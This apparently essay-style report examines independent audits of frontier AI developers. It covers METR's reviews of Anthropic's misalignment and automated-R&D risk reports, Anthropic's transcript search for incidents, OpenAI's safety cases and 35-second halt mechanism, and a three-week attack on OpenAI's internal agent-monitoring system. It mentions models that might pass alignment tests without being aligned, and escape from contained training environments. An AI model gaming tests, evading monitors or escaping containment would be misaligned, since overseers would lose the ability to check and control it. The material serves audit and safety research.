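Auditors also need some freedom to choose the criteria, because a company could pass a check of its own claims by promising very little. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures when necessary, and to compare the company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies.

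### When a sound finding misleads

An abstraction error, in Brundage and colleagues' terms, is a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as if it were enough to judge the whole. An auditor can make one without making any mistake in the tests themselves. Their account of where risk arises points to at least four ways for it to happen:

| Sound finding | Mistaken conclusion | What the auditor left out |
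|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests when tested alone | The product is safe from misuse | Tools and software that change what the model sees and does |
| The public product passed its tests | The company's AI poses little risk | Models that only its staff use |
| The technical safeguards work | The company will contain a dangerous model | Managers who can switch the safeguards off to meet a deadline |
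| The company's risk was low in July | Its risk is low in October | Models trained since then |

More testing of the same part doesn't help, since even a million more requests to the public chatbot would provide no evidence about a model the company hasn't released.

Anthropic made a closely related mistake when it searched for incidents using an incomplete list of transcripts to examine. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed another set of transcripts with access, which it discovered in August 2026 while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

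It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The second search had a much wider scope, but its rigour is harder to judge. It recovered all four known incidents, which by the failure-free formula supports only a catch rate above about 47% at 95% confidence. The supported rate may be lower because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. The developer also used its own model to review the transcripts. Planting disguised incidents among the transcripts would test the method better than scanning another 481 million transcripts.

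### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

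Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

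The public still saw less than METR did, because Anthropic had removed material from the public version of its own report. Some of the withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. The two judgements are compatible because the reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the alignment training or the safeguards. The reasoning resembles this inequality:

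P(the model causes a catastrophe) ≤ P(the model is capable of causing one)

If the probability on the right is one in 10,000 (an invented figure), the risk can be no higher, even if the model is certainly misaligned and every safeguard fails. But if capability rises until that probability is 50%, the inequality shows only that the risk is at most 50%. The case would then depend on the evidence about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers found inadequate. The conclusion about July's models therefore can't be assumed to hold for their successors.

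This review considered how models might cause harm inside and outside the company, a scope that suits AAL-2, but it involved little direct verification because it relied on one document written by the company under review. METR had more material for the first such exercise, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material.

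In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it, as it had done before. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff but counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

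### What more access revealed

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was a second review of the August report. For this review, Anthropic shared the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

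*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

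The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Even a careful reader could not have learned from the public version how close the estimate was, so better access mattered more here than closer reading.

METR has also done narrower, more direct testing. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, covered misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

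| METR's work | Scope | How METR checked |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on OpenAI's monitoring | One safeguard at one company | Two people tried to defeat it for three weeks |
| October review | One company's misalignment risk | Three reviewers read the internal report |
| November review | One company's risk from automated research | METR used the private report and extensive internal data |

Only the attack on OpenAI's monitoring tested a safeguard directly, and it took about six person-weeks, a small fraction of an AAL-1 budget. A company-wide audit would be stronger if it included several such tests of the safeguards its conclusion depends on most.

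### OpenAI's safety cases

Anthropic's August report assessed models that already existed in mid-July. OpenAI wants to make some of its safety arguments earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

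OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted in November, fits safety cases into a process with three stages:

- During research, OpenAI contains its models in closed environments. Frontier training has no live internet access.
- Before and during use by its own staff, it tests the models' alignment and monitors their behaviour.
- For outside users, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale.

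A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review adds a checkpoint that tests of released products don't provide.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. That is difficult for a public chatbot, which has no fixed context, but a training run in a closed environment has one. OpenAI decides which tools the model can use and which networks it can reach, so containment gives a general-purpose model something like an operational design domain (ODD). The safety argument is also simpler, because a model with no route to a hospital's computers can't break into them, even if it is misaligned.

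This works only if the training environment is actually contained. Anthropic's evaluations were also meant to be offline. An auditor of OpenAI's safety case should try to get out of the training environment and ask how the company would find out if someone connected it to the internet by mistake.

OpenAI also reports that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This claim suits a safety case because an auditor can test it. If 59 unannounced halts on randomly chosen jobs all took no more than 35 seconds, the auditor could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of halts take longer. But the 35 seconds start at the order, so the auditor would also need to measure how long people or monitors take to notice a problem and order a halt.

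OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its posts describe its own practices, so outsiders who rely on them have to trust the company's statements. The posts would be stronger evidence if auditors could examine a complete safety case, including the doubts that OpenAI rejected.

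### Objections and replies

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar business, and a $1 million audit costs one millionth of that. The price would matter more to a small company whose model barely qualified as frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues' lower recommendation for frontier developers in general reduces this burden but doesn't remove it.

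Finding enough auditors is harder. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom seem to evaluate models directly, while Anthropic has thousands. More money should help, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. At the hypothetical rate of $25,000 per person per month, that would pay nearly 50 people for five years, though METR has other projects to fund and few people have the expertise that new auditors need. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

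Better-funded audits can't fully resolve the conflict between secrecy and public scrutiny. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that some evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it is better to show it to evaluators, who then publish their reasoned conclusions. Under the November review's terms, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

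Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't criticise it and the field can't develop standards.

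Anthropic's eight claims partly answer Cotra's objection, because outsiders can dispute each one. But the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and another developer could choose different ones. The objection is strongest for alignment, where experts disagree about what counts as good evidence. It is much weaker for claims such as the 35-second halt, which auditors can verify with existing methods. An audit could sensibly begin with those, provided nobody treats success on them as evidence of alignment.

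Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should improve the evidence but could strengthen these ties.

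METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which counts in METR's favour. But in the May, October and November reviews, it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, so these reviews don't show what would happen if METR judged the risk to be high and Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but this doesn't cover friendships or a shared office.

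Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient reviewer, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, with standards approved by government. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or might gain from a market for audits, including METR, so outside review of their proposals would help too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced support for two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Legal standards could make it harder for a developer to dismiss an auditor it dislikes, but only if the final rules limit the developer's power to do so.

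Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so someone who suspects a developer of hiding a dangerous model can't get the assurance they want. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies and auditors begin pilots now, alongside research into making these audits feasible and affordable. Some parts of the audits, such as continuous automated monitoring of changes to a model's settings, may be practical sooner.

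Even an AAL-4 audit, which would rule out deception, could miss problems that the developer itself doesn't know about. Anthropic seems to have missed the fourth incident because its search was incomplete, and it found the missing transcripts only when it had to assemble them for someone else. AAL-1 auditors could have prompted the same discovery by asking for a complete list of test environments with internet access and checking a random sample of the environments that weren't on it.
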